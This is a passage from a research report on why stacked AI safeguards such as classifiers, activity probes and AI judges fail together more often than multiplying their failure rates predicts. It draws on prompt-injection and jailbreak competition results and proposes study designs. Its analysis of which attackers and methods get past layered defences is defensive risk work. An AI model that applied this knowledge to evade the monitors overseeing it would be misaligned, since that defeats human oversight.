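The argument for a positive covariance doesn't depend on which of these explanations is right, because attacker skill here means whatever sets a person's chance of a bypass, which can include patience and useful friends. The explanation does matter when applying the result elsewhere. Someone who abandons a game after two evenings might persist for months against a real target, and then differences due to effort would shrink while differences due to ability remained.

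A more serious limitation is that the challenges were separate tasks. Competitors could send a different message to each application, as many times as they liked, and needed to succeed only once on each, whereas a single message has to get past every layer of a stack. The competition therefore supports the claim that people who beat one AI safeguard tend to beat others, but 12.5 is not an estimate of the understatement factor for any deployed system.

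### Defences tested alone and together

LLMail-Inject, the competition in which teams tried to make an AI email assistant send a message without permission, comes closer to a real stack. Its 839 participants attacked each defence separately and then all of them combined. In one set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini was the assistant and the message also had to contain a figure from another email. The shares of teams that eventually succeeded were:

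- 60.0% against a text classifier
- 52.9% against a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions
- 44.0% against a detector that reads the model's internal activity
- 31.8% against an AI judge
- 16.6% against all four together.

The product of the four single rates is 4.4%, so the product rule's estimate is too low by a factor of 3.7. But every scenario requires getting the model to send the message at all, and multiplying the four rates counts that shared obstacle four times.

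This could account for the whole discrepancy. Suppose 64% of teams could get an undefended model to send the message, and that for those teams the four defences failed independently. The single rates would then imply a combined rate of 16.6%, exactly as observed. Teams would still differ in whether they could manipulate the model, but there would be no evidence that skill at beating the classifier helps with the judge. Teams also chose which scenarios to attempt, which would raise the combined rate too if mostly the stronger ones tried the full stack.

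After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same emails through several detectors, which avoids both problems. They used the 25,323 submissions from the main phase that got the model to send a message, whether or not a defence caught them at the time. The table compares the share of these submissions that every detector in a group missed with the product of the detectors' individual miss rates. The two activity detectors have the same design but read different models.

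| Detectors | Product of miss rates | Missed by all | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and first activity detector | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 |
| Text classifier and second activity detector | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Both activity detectors | 2.8% | 7.3% | 2.6 |
| All three | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| All three and the AI judge | 0.007% | 0.2% | about 30 |

In every case, emails that escaped one detector were more likely to escape another. The effect was weakest between the text classifier and an activity detector, which work differently. It was stronger between the two activity detectors, as we would expect if shared design adds to any effect attackers have. The last row is imprecise because it rests on only about 50 emails; the product rule predicts about two.

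However, in the same competition, emails that escaped detection were less likely to manipulate the model. Of about 180,000 emails that escaped detection, 4% got the model to send a message, compared with 19% of about 183,000 that a defence detected. If the two outcomes were independent, 5.6% of all the emails would have both escaped detection and manipulated the model, but only 2.0% did. Here the product rule overestimates joint success by a factor of 2.8.

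Part of this apparent trade-off is an artefact. Some participants sent harmless emails to see how the defences reacted, and these escape detection without achieving anything. The totals also include scenarios with no detector, where every email counts as undetected, and in many of those almost no attacks worked. But a real trade-off is also plausible, since changes that help an email escape detection may weaken its effect on the model. Such a trade-off makes a given attacker less likely to pass both layers, and it can offset the effect of differences between attackers.

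The two effects can operate at once, so it is more useful to compare teams than individual emails. Each record in the public dataset has an anonymous team identifier, a timestamp, and separate results for whether the email escaped detection and whether the model sent the message. An analyst could check whether the teams that were best at escaping detection were also best at getting the model to send the message, and could estimate how many teams could manipulate the model at all.

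A second phase of the competition used stronger defences, and nobody beat the full stack protecting GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging evidence for stacking defences, but we can't tell from zero successes how correlated the layers' failures were.

### Attacks and attackers that succeed against many models

A few participants produced most of the successes in the indirect prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but attempts were just as concentrated among a few participants, so this may reflect effort more than skill. A later experiment with the same attacks gives better evidence of whether success carries over.

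Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all 13 models in the competition and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 had been the hardest to beat, and only 44 attacks in the sample had beaten it. Those 44 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

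The attacks therefore fall roughly along a single scale of strength, and those that beat a hard target usually beat easy ones too. An attacker who can produce strong attacks has an advantage against every target. Few people seem to have found the most reusable attacks. The analysis identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of these families each came entirely from one participant.

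All these target models relied on their training alone, because the organisers had asked companies to switch off any additional filters. A filter may have less in common with a model's refusals than two models' refusals have with each other.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 AI models, with their safety training removed, to attack 29 target models. Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 test requests, using up to four automated methods and up to 25 tries per request. Across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, an attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84.

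A single trait of the attacker thus predicted success against many different targets, which is the condition for a positive covariance. The median curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted indicates how large the resulting error might be. On that curve, an attacker that scores 60% on the test gets answers to about 31% of requests from a target that also scores 60%, while an attacker that scores 40% gets answers to about 10% from the same target. By the bound derived earlier for two equally strong layers, a mixture of those two attackers would make the product rule too low by a factor of at most 1.4. Larger errors require wider gaps, like the one between 2% and 60% in the running example.

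Four early Llama models did not fit the trend. They stayed robust even against attackers far more capable than themselves, so how hard they were to break depended less on the attacker. A safeguard like this adds little covariance, so the product rule is more accurate for it. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training caused this robustness, and note that the Llama 2 models were known for sometimes refusing harmless requests.

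Human expertise also seems to give a general advantage. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares attacks that domain experts and a random search each assembled from the same fixed pool of components. The experts' attacks had a higher average success rate against every model. For the two most susceptible models, ten combinations of model and subject ranked in nearly the same order under both approaches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The experts exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively. Their largest gains usually came where the safeguards were already weak against random search, so the strongest safeguards may be less sensitive to skill, at least in percentage points.

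### Whether AI assistance narrows the gap

If AI tools helped novices more than experts, the two groups' bypass rates would move closer together, which would make the product rule more accurate. In the running example, suppose novices' chance of passing each safeguard rose from 2% to 20% while experts' stayed at 60%. The product rule would then understate the joint bypass rate by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 7.7, but the true rate would triple, from 1.84% to 5.6%, because more novices would get through.

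Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking competition and gave them an AI assistant. Among participants who reported little security expertise but a lot of experience using AI, 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those who reported neither security expertise nor AI experience, 85% solved one or none. The highest scorers generally reported both.

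AI assistance therefore helped some novices, but it also made skill with AI matter. Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The less experienced users also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the assistant's safety restrictions interfered. Two of the three people with at least intermediate security knowledge but little AI experience solved at most one challenge. These groups are very small and participants rated their own expertise, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

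*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) likewise finds that an AI system for security tasks helped a novice get started by providing structure and guidance, though it raised problems of trust and dependency. The study covers a single case and provides little evidence of how far a novice can eventually get.

Autonomous agents could narrow the gap more, because the user's skill matters less when the AI does all the work. Tang and colleagues ran several agents on the same challenges. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours for under $100, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The same agent scored only 1,100 with a weaker model. All the agents used models released in 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

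The agents' strengths also differed from those of people. On one cryptography challenge, 75% of agents succeeded, compared with 51% of human teams, while people did better at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). If something similar holds for AI safeguards, human and automated attackers may not fit on one scale of skill, and the attackers who struggle with one safeguard could differ from those who struggle with another.

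Most of this evidence concerns ordinary hacking. In a study of attacks on AI safeguards, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarise the successful attacks from the second phase of LLMail-Inject and write 500 new ones. Without refinement, 90 of the new attacks (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. A beginner with such a tool would have some of the experts' ability from the start, though the low success rate against the stronger model suggests that much of the gap between beginners and experts remains.

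### Skill at bypassing safeguards and skill at causing harm

Someone who can get a forbidden answer out of an AI system can't necessarily use it. Producing a working weapon or breaking into a company's network takes knowledge of the field, and often equipment and practice. The HackerOne competition and LLMail-Inject measured only the ability to manipulate AI systems. Competitors needed no knowledge of biology or chemistry, and their successes harmed nobody.

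A person can have either ability without the other. The participants in Tang and colleagues' study who knew about security but got little out of the AI had only the subject knowledge. A hobbyist who enjoys defeating chatbots may be good at it but lack subject knowledge.

Panfilov and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar difference. Their attacker models' success correlated more strongly with test scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. However, capable models score well on nearly everything, and multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasiveness. If the pattern holds for people, an experienced chemist isn't necessarily an expert at bypassing safeguards, and a harm estimate should treat the two skills separately.

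### Competitors and real attackers

None of these studies sampled malicious users, and the size of the product rule's error depends heavily on who is in the sample. If we count all 504 people who registered in the HackerOne data, including those who never solved anything and may never have tried, the rule predicts that about one person in 400,000 would solve all 11 challenges. The true share is 14%, about 57,000 times the prediction. If we count only the 123 who solved the ten easier challenges, the prediction is exactly right, because people in that group differ only on the last challenge.

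An organiser can therefore get almost any factor by choosing whom to admit. A developer who tests safeguards only with hired professionals has a sample more like the 123. The testers may find excellent attacks, but their results will probably show little correlation between safeguards, even if the correlation among all attackers is large.

Recruitment also affects the mix of participants in less obvious ways. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a competition with 299 participants in three tracks: 29 in a track for students taking a course, 265 in the standard track and 5 in the expert track. The organisers recruited through university staff, security courses and open registration, and offered prizes and public rankings. The 1.7% share in the expert track reflects those decisions, so it would be a mistake to use it in a risk model as the share of experts among people who misuse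 AI.

Competitors also face different incentives from criminals. They risk nothing when an attempt fails, and rules and prizes direct their effort towards particular targets. Teams in LLMail-Inject were also told how each defence worked, perhaps in more detail than a real attacker would know. But someone with a strong motive may spend far longer on one target than any competitor would, or pay a specialist.

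Developers' records of misuse are a more natural place to look for the true mix of attackers, but they would have their own bias. They contain the people the developer caught, and the most skilled attackers are the least likely to be caught. A count of banned accounts would therefore understate the share of experts. In the running example, experts make up 5% of attackers but 98% of those who get past two safeguards, so missing even a few of them could badly distort an estimate.

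## Separating attacker skill from other causes of joint failure

Bypasses of two safeguards can be correlated even if every attacker is equally skilled. There are at least four possible causes of a correlation:

- Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in the way.
- The safeguards have something in common, such as an underlying model or training data, so the same trick works on both.
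- The grader (the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful) makes the same mistake when judging both safeguards.
- Attackers differ in skill.

The cause of joint failure matters because using less similar safeguards removes only the effect of shared flaws. If the apparent failures come from grading errors, the safeguards may be working better than they appear to.

### Why a table of bypasses doesn't reveal the cause

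A test of two safeguards usually ends in a table with four counts. These are the counts for the running example.

| | Pass the second safeguard | Fail at the second safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first safeguard | 1,838 | 3,062 |
| Fail at the first safeguard | 3,062 | 92,038 |

In this example, the safeguards fail together because attackers are a mix of novices and experts, but any of the other causes could produce the same table. Suppose instead that all attackers are alike and 5% of requests are easy, so that attempts pass each safeguard 60% of the time on those and 2% of the time on the rest. The table would be the same, but the risk would differ because any attacker could succeed by switching to an easy request, whereas in the original example 95% of attackers nearly always fail.

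The same counts could also arise if attackers and requests were all alike, but 1.74% of attempts hit a flaw that bypasses both safeguards and the rest passed each safeguard independently 3.2% of the time. A grader could also produce these counts by wrongly marking every answer to 1.74% of requests as harmful, whichever safeguard is being tested. The true joint bypass rate would then be only about 0.1%.

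Apart from the total, the table contains three independent numbers: the average bypass rate at each safeguard and the share of attempts that pass both. Even the model with only novices and experts has five unknowns: the experts' share and each group's bypass rate at each safeguard. Many different combinations of values therefore fit the table perfectly.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tests can err together because they work in a similar way, for example by measuring the same biomarker, or because they all depend on how severe the illness is. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a paper on tests for a bacterial infection, states that K yes-or-no tests provide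 2ᴷ − 1 independent numbers and that a model can't have more unknowns than that. A model with two hidden groups therefore needs at least three tests, and one that also lets individuals vary within each group needs four.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much of the correlation comes from the requests. They applied seven safeguards to each of two small open models and attacked them with an automated search, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs. The safeguards were a likelihood filter, a check for unusual text, a guard model, two probes of the model's internal activity, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that pools the model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt.

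They distinguish three quantities, and a test of one can't stand in for another:

- **Same request:** whether a given harmful request can get past each safeguard when the attacker tailors a separate prompt to each.
- **Same prompt:** whether one prompt gets past both safeguards.
- **Whole stack:** how often an attacker who targets all the safeguards at once succeeds.

In the same-request test on Vicuna-7B, the less resistant of the two models, none of the 15 safeguard pairs that excluded the guard model was distinguishable from two attacks on an unprotected model. The pairs had phi values between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model three times with no safeguards, success in one run correlated with success in another at an average phi of 0.62, with the three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, so the pairs' high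 phi values are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

We can learn little from this comparison about safeguards that work well. If a filter stops almost nothing, attacking the model behind it is effectively attacking the unprotected model again, and most of these safeguards were nearly that weak. The guard model stopped most attacks, but so few got past it that its phi values, all between 0.01 and 0.11, are hard to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards sometimes fail.

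They estimated in two ways how much of the correlation request difficulty explains. The first method measures each request's difficulty by how often attacks on the unprotected model succeeded. Holding this measure constant reduces the average phi for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. The second method fits a statistical model in which requests differ in difficulty and bypasses are otherwise independent. That model predicts a phi of 0.487, 83% of the observed value. The 71% is probably somewhat low, because three runs per request measure difficulty only roughly, so the adjustment doesn't remove all of difficulty's effect.

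Both percentages vary. By the first method, difficulty explained 34% of the correlation on Llama-2-7b-chat and 48% on Vicuna, where the attack method was also different.

There was little sign that shared components made the safeguards fail together. The two probes read the same model and learned from the same data, yet their phi of 0.646 was only 0.026 above the level with no safeguards. The grader did affect the measured phi. It declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found most of those harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted all 240 as failed attacks, the phi between runs on the unprotected model would have been 0.69 instead of 0.62.

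The same-prompt test shows that safeguards can seem to share a flaw because they protect the same model. Two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so the same model gave the same answers behind both. The test counted each harmful answer as a bypass, so the two safeguards' results matched exactly and phi was 1. Their results also matched those of the unprotected model exactly, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running every prompt with no safeguard as well.

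The whole-stack test left out the guard model, which would otherwise have stopped nearly everything. Attacks on the remaining six layers together succeeded in 57.3% of cases. When the layers were attacked separately, all six failed on only 47.3% of requests. Using that figure to predict the stack's failure rate already allows for correlation, because it counts the requests on which every layer failed. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates, which ranged from 65% to 75%, gives a much worse prediction of about 14%.

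Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between the members. Some interaction clearly occurs, since the full seven-layer stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no member refused alone. Chance probably also contributes, because the search is partly random. If a search succeeds on a request 90% of the time, six separate searches have only a 53% chance of all succeeding, but an attack on the stack has to succeed only once.

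The study's second attack method, in which an AI model rewrites its own prompts, is the closest it comes to varying the attacker. With about a thirtieth of the first method's search budget, it beat the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first method. Against the other six safeguards, it succeeded 7% to 24% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for the first method. In a population that used both methods, the attackers who did better against the guard model would do worse against every other safeguard, so the covariance across attackers between success against the guard model and success against each other safeguard would be negative. Two programs with unequal budgets are a poor substitute for a human population, but these results are a reason not to assume that one scale of skill fits every safeguard.

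### Rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions

The layers in Yang's study don't wrap the same model, so a shared model can't explain why they fail together. Yang gave 1,119 labelled actions to a layer of 174 fixed rules and to four AI judges, and counted misses among the 560 actions that a layer should have blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers. The table uses strict scoring, which counts passing an action to a human reviewer as a miss. It lists each pair's effective number of layers and the floor, which is what that number would be under perfect coupling.

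| Pair | Median phi | Effective number of layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 0.43 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one AI judge | 0.01 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

The pairs that include rules come close to two full layers, but Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because the dataset was too small to pass a test of independence. On 558 risky commands from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the rule pairs were only about halfway between the floor and independence.

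Having the same developer doesn't explain why the judges fail together. Pairing each of the original four judges with one from another company, DeepSeek, was still worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Judges from different companies could still share training data, and some actions may be hard for any language model to assess.

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' joint failure comes from hard actions. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty as the share of other layers that missed it. When those layers were the two remaining judges, difficulty explained 61.8% of the excess joint misses under strict scoring and 53.9% under a more lenient rule that counts human review as a catch. Adding the rule layer to the measure, with the same actions and pairs, cut these shares to 48.1% and 31.8%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges.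 Yang concludes that the data do not determine what share of the excess comes from difficulty, and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

Wrong labels, like a grader's mistakes, can make judges appear to fail together. If an action looks dangerous but is harmless, and it is labeled "block", every judge that correctly allows it will be counted as missing it.

Neither study varies attacker skill across a human population. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two search programs, and Yang's study had no attackers. The requests or actions vary instead, and their difficulty takes the place of skill in the same mathematics. These results are therefore good evidence that a hidden variable can make AI safeguards fail together, but they provide no evidence about how much of the effect comes from differences between people.

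### A study that would isolate skill

To measure the effect of skill, researchers need to test the same people on each safeguard alone and on all the safeguards together, over several tasks. The tasks can be harmless stand-ins, such as getting a model to reveal a secret word. Participants should range from beginners to specialists.

Each participant would also attack the model with no safeguards, so that the researchers can tell who can manipulate the model at all. The researchers would randomize the order of the safeguards and which tasks are paired with which safeguards. They would record every attempt and the time spent on it, then run each message through every safeguard to see which ones it would have passed. Two graders who don't know which safeguard was in place would score the answers.

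Each possible cause then has its own comparison.

| Cause | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Easy and hard requests | Different people on the same task |
| Attacker skill | The same person on different tasks and different safeguards |
| Shared components | The same person and task at two safeguards, after allowing for how that person and that task do elsewhere |
| Grader error | Two graders' verdicts on the same answers |

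The important comparison is the one for skill, which tests whether people who beat the input filter on one task are also more likely to beat the output classifier on another. If they are, an easy request can't be the reason, because the two tasks involve different requests. These people might know of a flaw common to both safeguards, and that knowledge counts as skill in the broad sense used so far. To check for this, the researchers could include a pair of safeguards built separately, by different methods, and see whether the link persists.

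The LLMail-Inject records that Abdelnabi and colleagues released come close to this design, though teams chose for themselves what to attack.

### A model with a term for each cause

A logistic model can combine these comparisons. It works with the odds of a bypass, p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that person i gets past safeguard d on task t in one attempt. The model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α_d + β_t + u_i.

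The safeguard term α_d is the log-odds that an attacker of average skill gets past safeguard d on a task of average difficulty, so a higher value means a weaker safeguard. The task term β_t is positive for tasks easier than average and negative for harder ones. The attacker term u_i is positive for attackers more skilled than average. Adding 1 to any of the three terms multiplies the odds of a bypass by about 2.7.

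Researchers usually assume the attacker terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, everyone is equally skilled. If σ is 2, an attacker one standard deviation above average has 7.4 times the average attacker's odds of success. In the running example, the gap between the novice's 2% and the expert's 60% is 4.3 on the log-odds scale, so the expert's odds are about 74 times as high.

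Alotaibi and Ahmed's statistical model has terms for the safeguard and the request, so only the attacker term is new. Test designers use the same structure. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on ability minus difficulty, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains.

That version assumes that skill helps equally against every safeguard, so any variation in skill must produce a positive covariance. Replacing u_i with λ_d × u_i, where λ_d measures how much skill helps against safeguard d, removes this assumption. λ_d is zero for a safeguard that is equally hard for everyone and negative for one that experts pass less often than novices.

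*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect such differences. It fitted models of this kind to 192 AI models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. In every benchmark, the equivalent of λ varied about tenfold between questions, and the data were inconsistent with a constant value. The test-takers were AI models, not attackers, so the result is only a reason for caution about assuming that λ is constant for attackers.

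### The joint rate that skill alone would produce

Once the model has been fitted, an analyst can calculate how often two safeguards would fail together if differences in skill were the only cause of correlation. For a person of skill u, the analyst predicts the chance of passing the first safeguard on each task and averages over tasks to get p₁(u). The same steps for the second safeguard give p₂(u). Then

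joint rate from skill alone = average over attackers of p₁(u) × p₂(u).

If skill is normally distributed, this average is an integral that a computer can evaluate numerically. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, uses an integral of the same form. It multiplies the tests' probabilities for a given patient, then averages the product over a normally distributed patient effect.

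An example with two groups of attackers avoids the integral. Suppose both safeguards have a term of −3. Skill is measured from the novices' level, so novices have u = 0 and experts have u = 3. One attacker in ten is an expert. Half the tasks are easy (β = 1) and half are hard (β = −1). Novices then bypass each safeguard 11.9% of the time on easy tasks and 1.8% on hard ones, while experts bypass it 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. The average bypass rate for each safeguard is 11.2%.

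| Calculation | Joint bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 1.25% |
| Allowing for skill | 2.92% |
| Allowing for skill and task difficulty | 3.69% |

Differences in attacker skill alone make the product rule's estimate too low by a factor of 2.3. Task difficulty adds another 0.76 percentage points, bringing the predicted rate of joint failure to 3.69%. If people in the study beat both safeguards together 4.5% of the time, the remaining 0.8 points would have to come from other causes, such as shared components, grading errors or a change in how people attack when they face both safeguards at once. The measured rate could also be below 3.69% if changes that help a message get past one safeguard make it less effective against the other.

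The split between skill and task difficulty depends slightly on which is adjusted for first. Task difficulty accounts for 0.47 points if it comes first and 0.76 if skill does, because easy tasks raise experts' chances by more percentage points than novices'. An analyst should therefore report the order.

### Where such a study could go wrong

Learning between rounds can be mistaken for differences in skill. Someone who beats the first safeguard may discover something that helps with the second, and the two results will then be correlated even if everyone started out equally skilled. A similar problem arises when researchers estimate the size of a population from overlapping lists. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* separates two reasons why the same people appear on several lists: being on one list can make a person more likely to join the next,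 and some people are more likely to join any list. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that researchers can model the first effect when samples are taken in a known order. That is a reason to record times, randomise the order of safeguards, and add a term for the round to the model.

Dropout can distort the estimate in either direction. If discouraged participants leave and the analyst counts their missing results as failures, the same people will seem to fail everywhere, which exaggerates the correlation. Leaving those results out can understate it, because the later rounds then contain mostly stronger participants, who differ less from one another. Paying people for each completed session, whether or not they succeed, would reduce the problem.

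Good safeguards leave few successes to analyse. If researchers drew 200 people at random from the running example's population, about ten would be experts, and fewer than four of the 200 would get past both safeguards in one attempt each. Recruiting 100 novices and 100 experts instead would give about 36 joint successes. The researchers could then weight the two groups by their shares among real attackers.

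The spread of attacker skill is also hard to estimate when few attacks succeed. Coull and Agresti (1999) studied a model for estimating animal populations in which the log-odds of capture are the sum of a term for the animal and a term for the occasion. When captures are rare or animals differ a lot, very different estimates fit the data almost equally well. Models that treat all animals as alike give much narrower ranges, but Coull and Agresti describe these as usually far too optimistic. The product rule likewise does worst when bypasses are rare and attackers differ a lot in skill.

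A larger sample may not be enough to determine the shape of the skill distribution. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* shows that reasonable models of how animals differ in how easily they are caught can predict nearly identical data from populations of very different sizes. The problem should be milder for safeguards, because researchers can count the attackers who fail but not the animals that escape every trap. But predictions for stacks of many safeguards depend on the few most skilled attackers, and a study may include hardly any of them. It would be sensible to fit several distributions and report how much their predicted joint failure rates differ.

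Skill may also have several dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between AI models' results across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Two of the three, truthfulness and strictness in refusing, were almost unrelated. If disguising a request and manipulating a model's internal representation of it are similarly separate skills, a single term for attacker skill is not enough.

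The model can instead give each person a separate skill for each safeguard and estimate the correlation between those skills. This requires several tasks per safeguard to distinguish a person's skill from luck. If the skills are unrelated, a model with a single attacker term could overstate the joint bypass rate, because a person's repeated success at one safeguard would raise their predicted success at the other.

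## Putting attacker skill into a risk estimate

An analyst who knows how often attackers in each skill tier get past each safeguard can correct the product rule by reversing its two steps, multiplying those rates within each tier before averaging across tiers.

For two safeguards, let wₖ be the share of attempts that come from tier k, and let aₖ and bₖ be that tier's bypass rates. Then

joint bypass rate = sum over all tiers of wₖ × aₖ × bₖ.

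Each additional safeguard adds another factor. In the running example, experts contribute 5% × 60% × 60%, or 1.8%, and novices contribute 95% × 2% × 2%, or 0.038%. The total is 1.838%, which matches the head count. The weights are shares of attempts, so someone who makes 100 attempts counts 100 times. Estimating how many people ever succeed requires the formula for repeated attempts.

### Which numbers to measure

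Experts account for 98% of the joint bypass rate, so errors in the estimates for experts matter most. If novices' bypass rate at each safeguard were twice as high, the joint rate would rise only from 1.84% to 1.95%. It would rise to 3.64% if experts' share of attackers were twice as high, and fall to 0.49% if their bypass rate at each safeguard were half as high. Novices would contribute as much as experts only if there were 900 novices for every expert.

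The best way to measure the experts' contribution is to test them against both safeguards at once. If 50 experts make one attempt each and 18 pass both, a 95% confidence interval for their joint rate runs from about 24% to 50%. If experts make 5% of all attempts, they would add between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate of passing both safeguards. This estimate holds whether or not the two bypasses are independent among experts.

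Direct testing works less well for novices. If none of 200 novices gets past both safeguards, their joint rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would add 1.4 percentage points to the total, nearly as much as the experts do. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. An analyst will usually have to multiply the novices' separately measured rates for each safeguard and justify the assumption that the safeguards fail independently within that tier.

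Uncertainty about a tier's rates also raises the estimate. Suppose experts bypass both safeguards at the same rate, which is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Their expected joint rate is the average of 16% and 64%, which is 40%, while squaring the average rate of 60% gives only 36%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their cyber risk models, which combine several specialists' judgements. They take all the numbers for each simulated outcome from one specialist, so they never pair one person's high estimate for one step with another's low estimate for the next.

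### Variation within a tier

The tiered calculation is still too low if skill varies within a tier, as the earlier split between weaker and stronger experts showed. In a wider split, half the experts might pass each safeguard 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Their average is still 60%, but 45% of them pass both safeguards (the average of 81% and 9%). This raises the joint bypass rate to 2.29%, compared with 1.84% if all experts are alike.

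This error also grows with the number of safeguards. With three, the true joint rate would be 1.89%, while a calculation that treats all experts as alike gives 1.08%. With four, the figures are 1.66% and 0.65%.

An analyst can detect such variation by testing the same experts on both safeguards. In this example, experts who get past the first safeguard get past the second 75% of the time, compared with 60% for experts in general. This gap means either that the tier is too broad or that the safeguards share a flaw. Splitting the tier would fix the first problem, but each new tier needs its own testers and an estimate of its share of attempts.

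### Upper bounds

If nobody can justify assuming that safeguards fail independently within each tier, the analyst can still put an upper bound on the joint bypass rate. The simplest bound, given by Eslamimehr, is the smallest of the safeguards' average bypass rates. In the running example this is 4.9%, so the developer gets no credit for the second safeguard.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a ceiling that can be lower than the smallest average bypass rate. It is the average, across tiers, of the smaller of the two bypass rates in each tier. In the earlier example with the reversed second safeguard, novices pass the first safeguard 2% of the time and the second 10%, so at most 2% of them can pass both. Experts pass the second only 2% of the time, so the same limit applies to them. The tier-by-tier ceiling is therefore 2.0%, while the smallest average rate is 4.9%. If bypasses are independent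 within tiers, the true rate of passing both is 0.25%.

The tier-by-tier ceiling is lower only when different safeguards are strongest against different tiers. The original second safeguard is exactly as hard to beat as the first for attackers in every tier, so the ceiling stays at 4.9%.

An analyst may be able to defend independence for only one tier. If there is good evidence that it holds for novices, the ceiling is 0.038% for novices plus 5% × 60% for experts, or about 3.04%. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns experts, the tier for which direct testing works best.

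### What a red team's results apply to

A red team is a group of people who attack a system to test it. In the running example, if half of a red team's members were experts, the team would pass each safeguard 31% of the time and both safeguards 18% of the time. As an estimate for users, 18% is about ten times too high.

Using only the red team's ratio produces an error in the other direction. The team's joint rate is 1.9 times the product of its average rates. Multiplying the users' product of 0.24% by 1.9 gives 0.45%, about a quarter of the true 1.84%.

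Measuring the second safeguard only on attacks that get past the first doesn't solve the problem either. That conditional rate is correct for the group tested, but it changes with the share of experts in the group. It is 58% for the half-expert team, 37.5% for the users in the running example, and 15% for a population with 1% experts.

Results reported by skill tier can be applied to a population with a different mix of attackers. If the team reports that its experts pass both safeguards 36% of the time and its novices 0.04%, an analyst who expects 5% of attackers to be experts and 95% to be novices can weight those figures to get an overall pass rate of 1.84%. This works only if "expert" means the same thing in the team's results and in the analyst's population.

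For Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received about 800 applications and invited 405 people. They asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters. They used an AI model to score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest-scoring applicants. Most of those invited had jailbreaking experience, and a notable share were full-time bug hunters.

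That is a sensible way to look for serious weaknesses, but it makes the group more skilled than the applicants, let alone the public. The published experience levels cover everyone invited, but only about 183 of them became active. The main results show how many questions each participant got answered, without separating participants by experience. Breaking the results down by experience as well would let an analyst reweight them for a different population.

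In the same study, about 14% of a sample of prompts from the programme succeeded against the model with only its own safety training. When Anthropic added an input classifier, the figure fell to 2%, and when it also added an output classifier, the figure fell to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore let through about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That fraction could be different for ordinary users' attacks, because the prompts came from a selected group.

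### How existing risk models treat skill

Murray, Quarks and colleagues published nine cyber risk models in December 2025. Each model covers attackers of one skill level, from amateurs to the most capable state hackers, attacking one kind of target. The models therefore meet the main requirement of a tiered calculation, which is to avoid averaging amateurs with state hackers.

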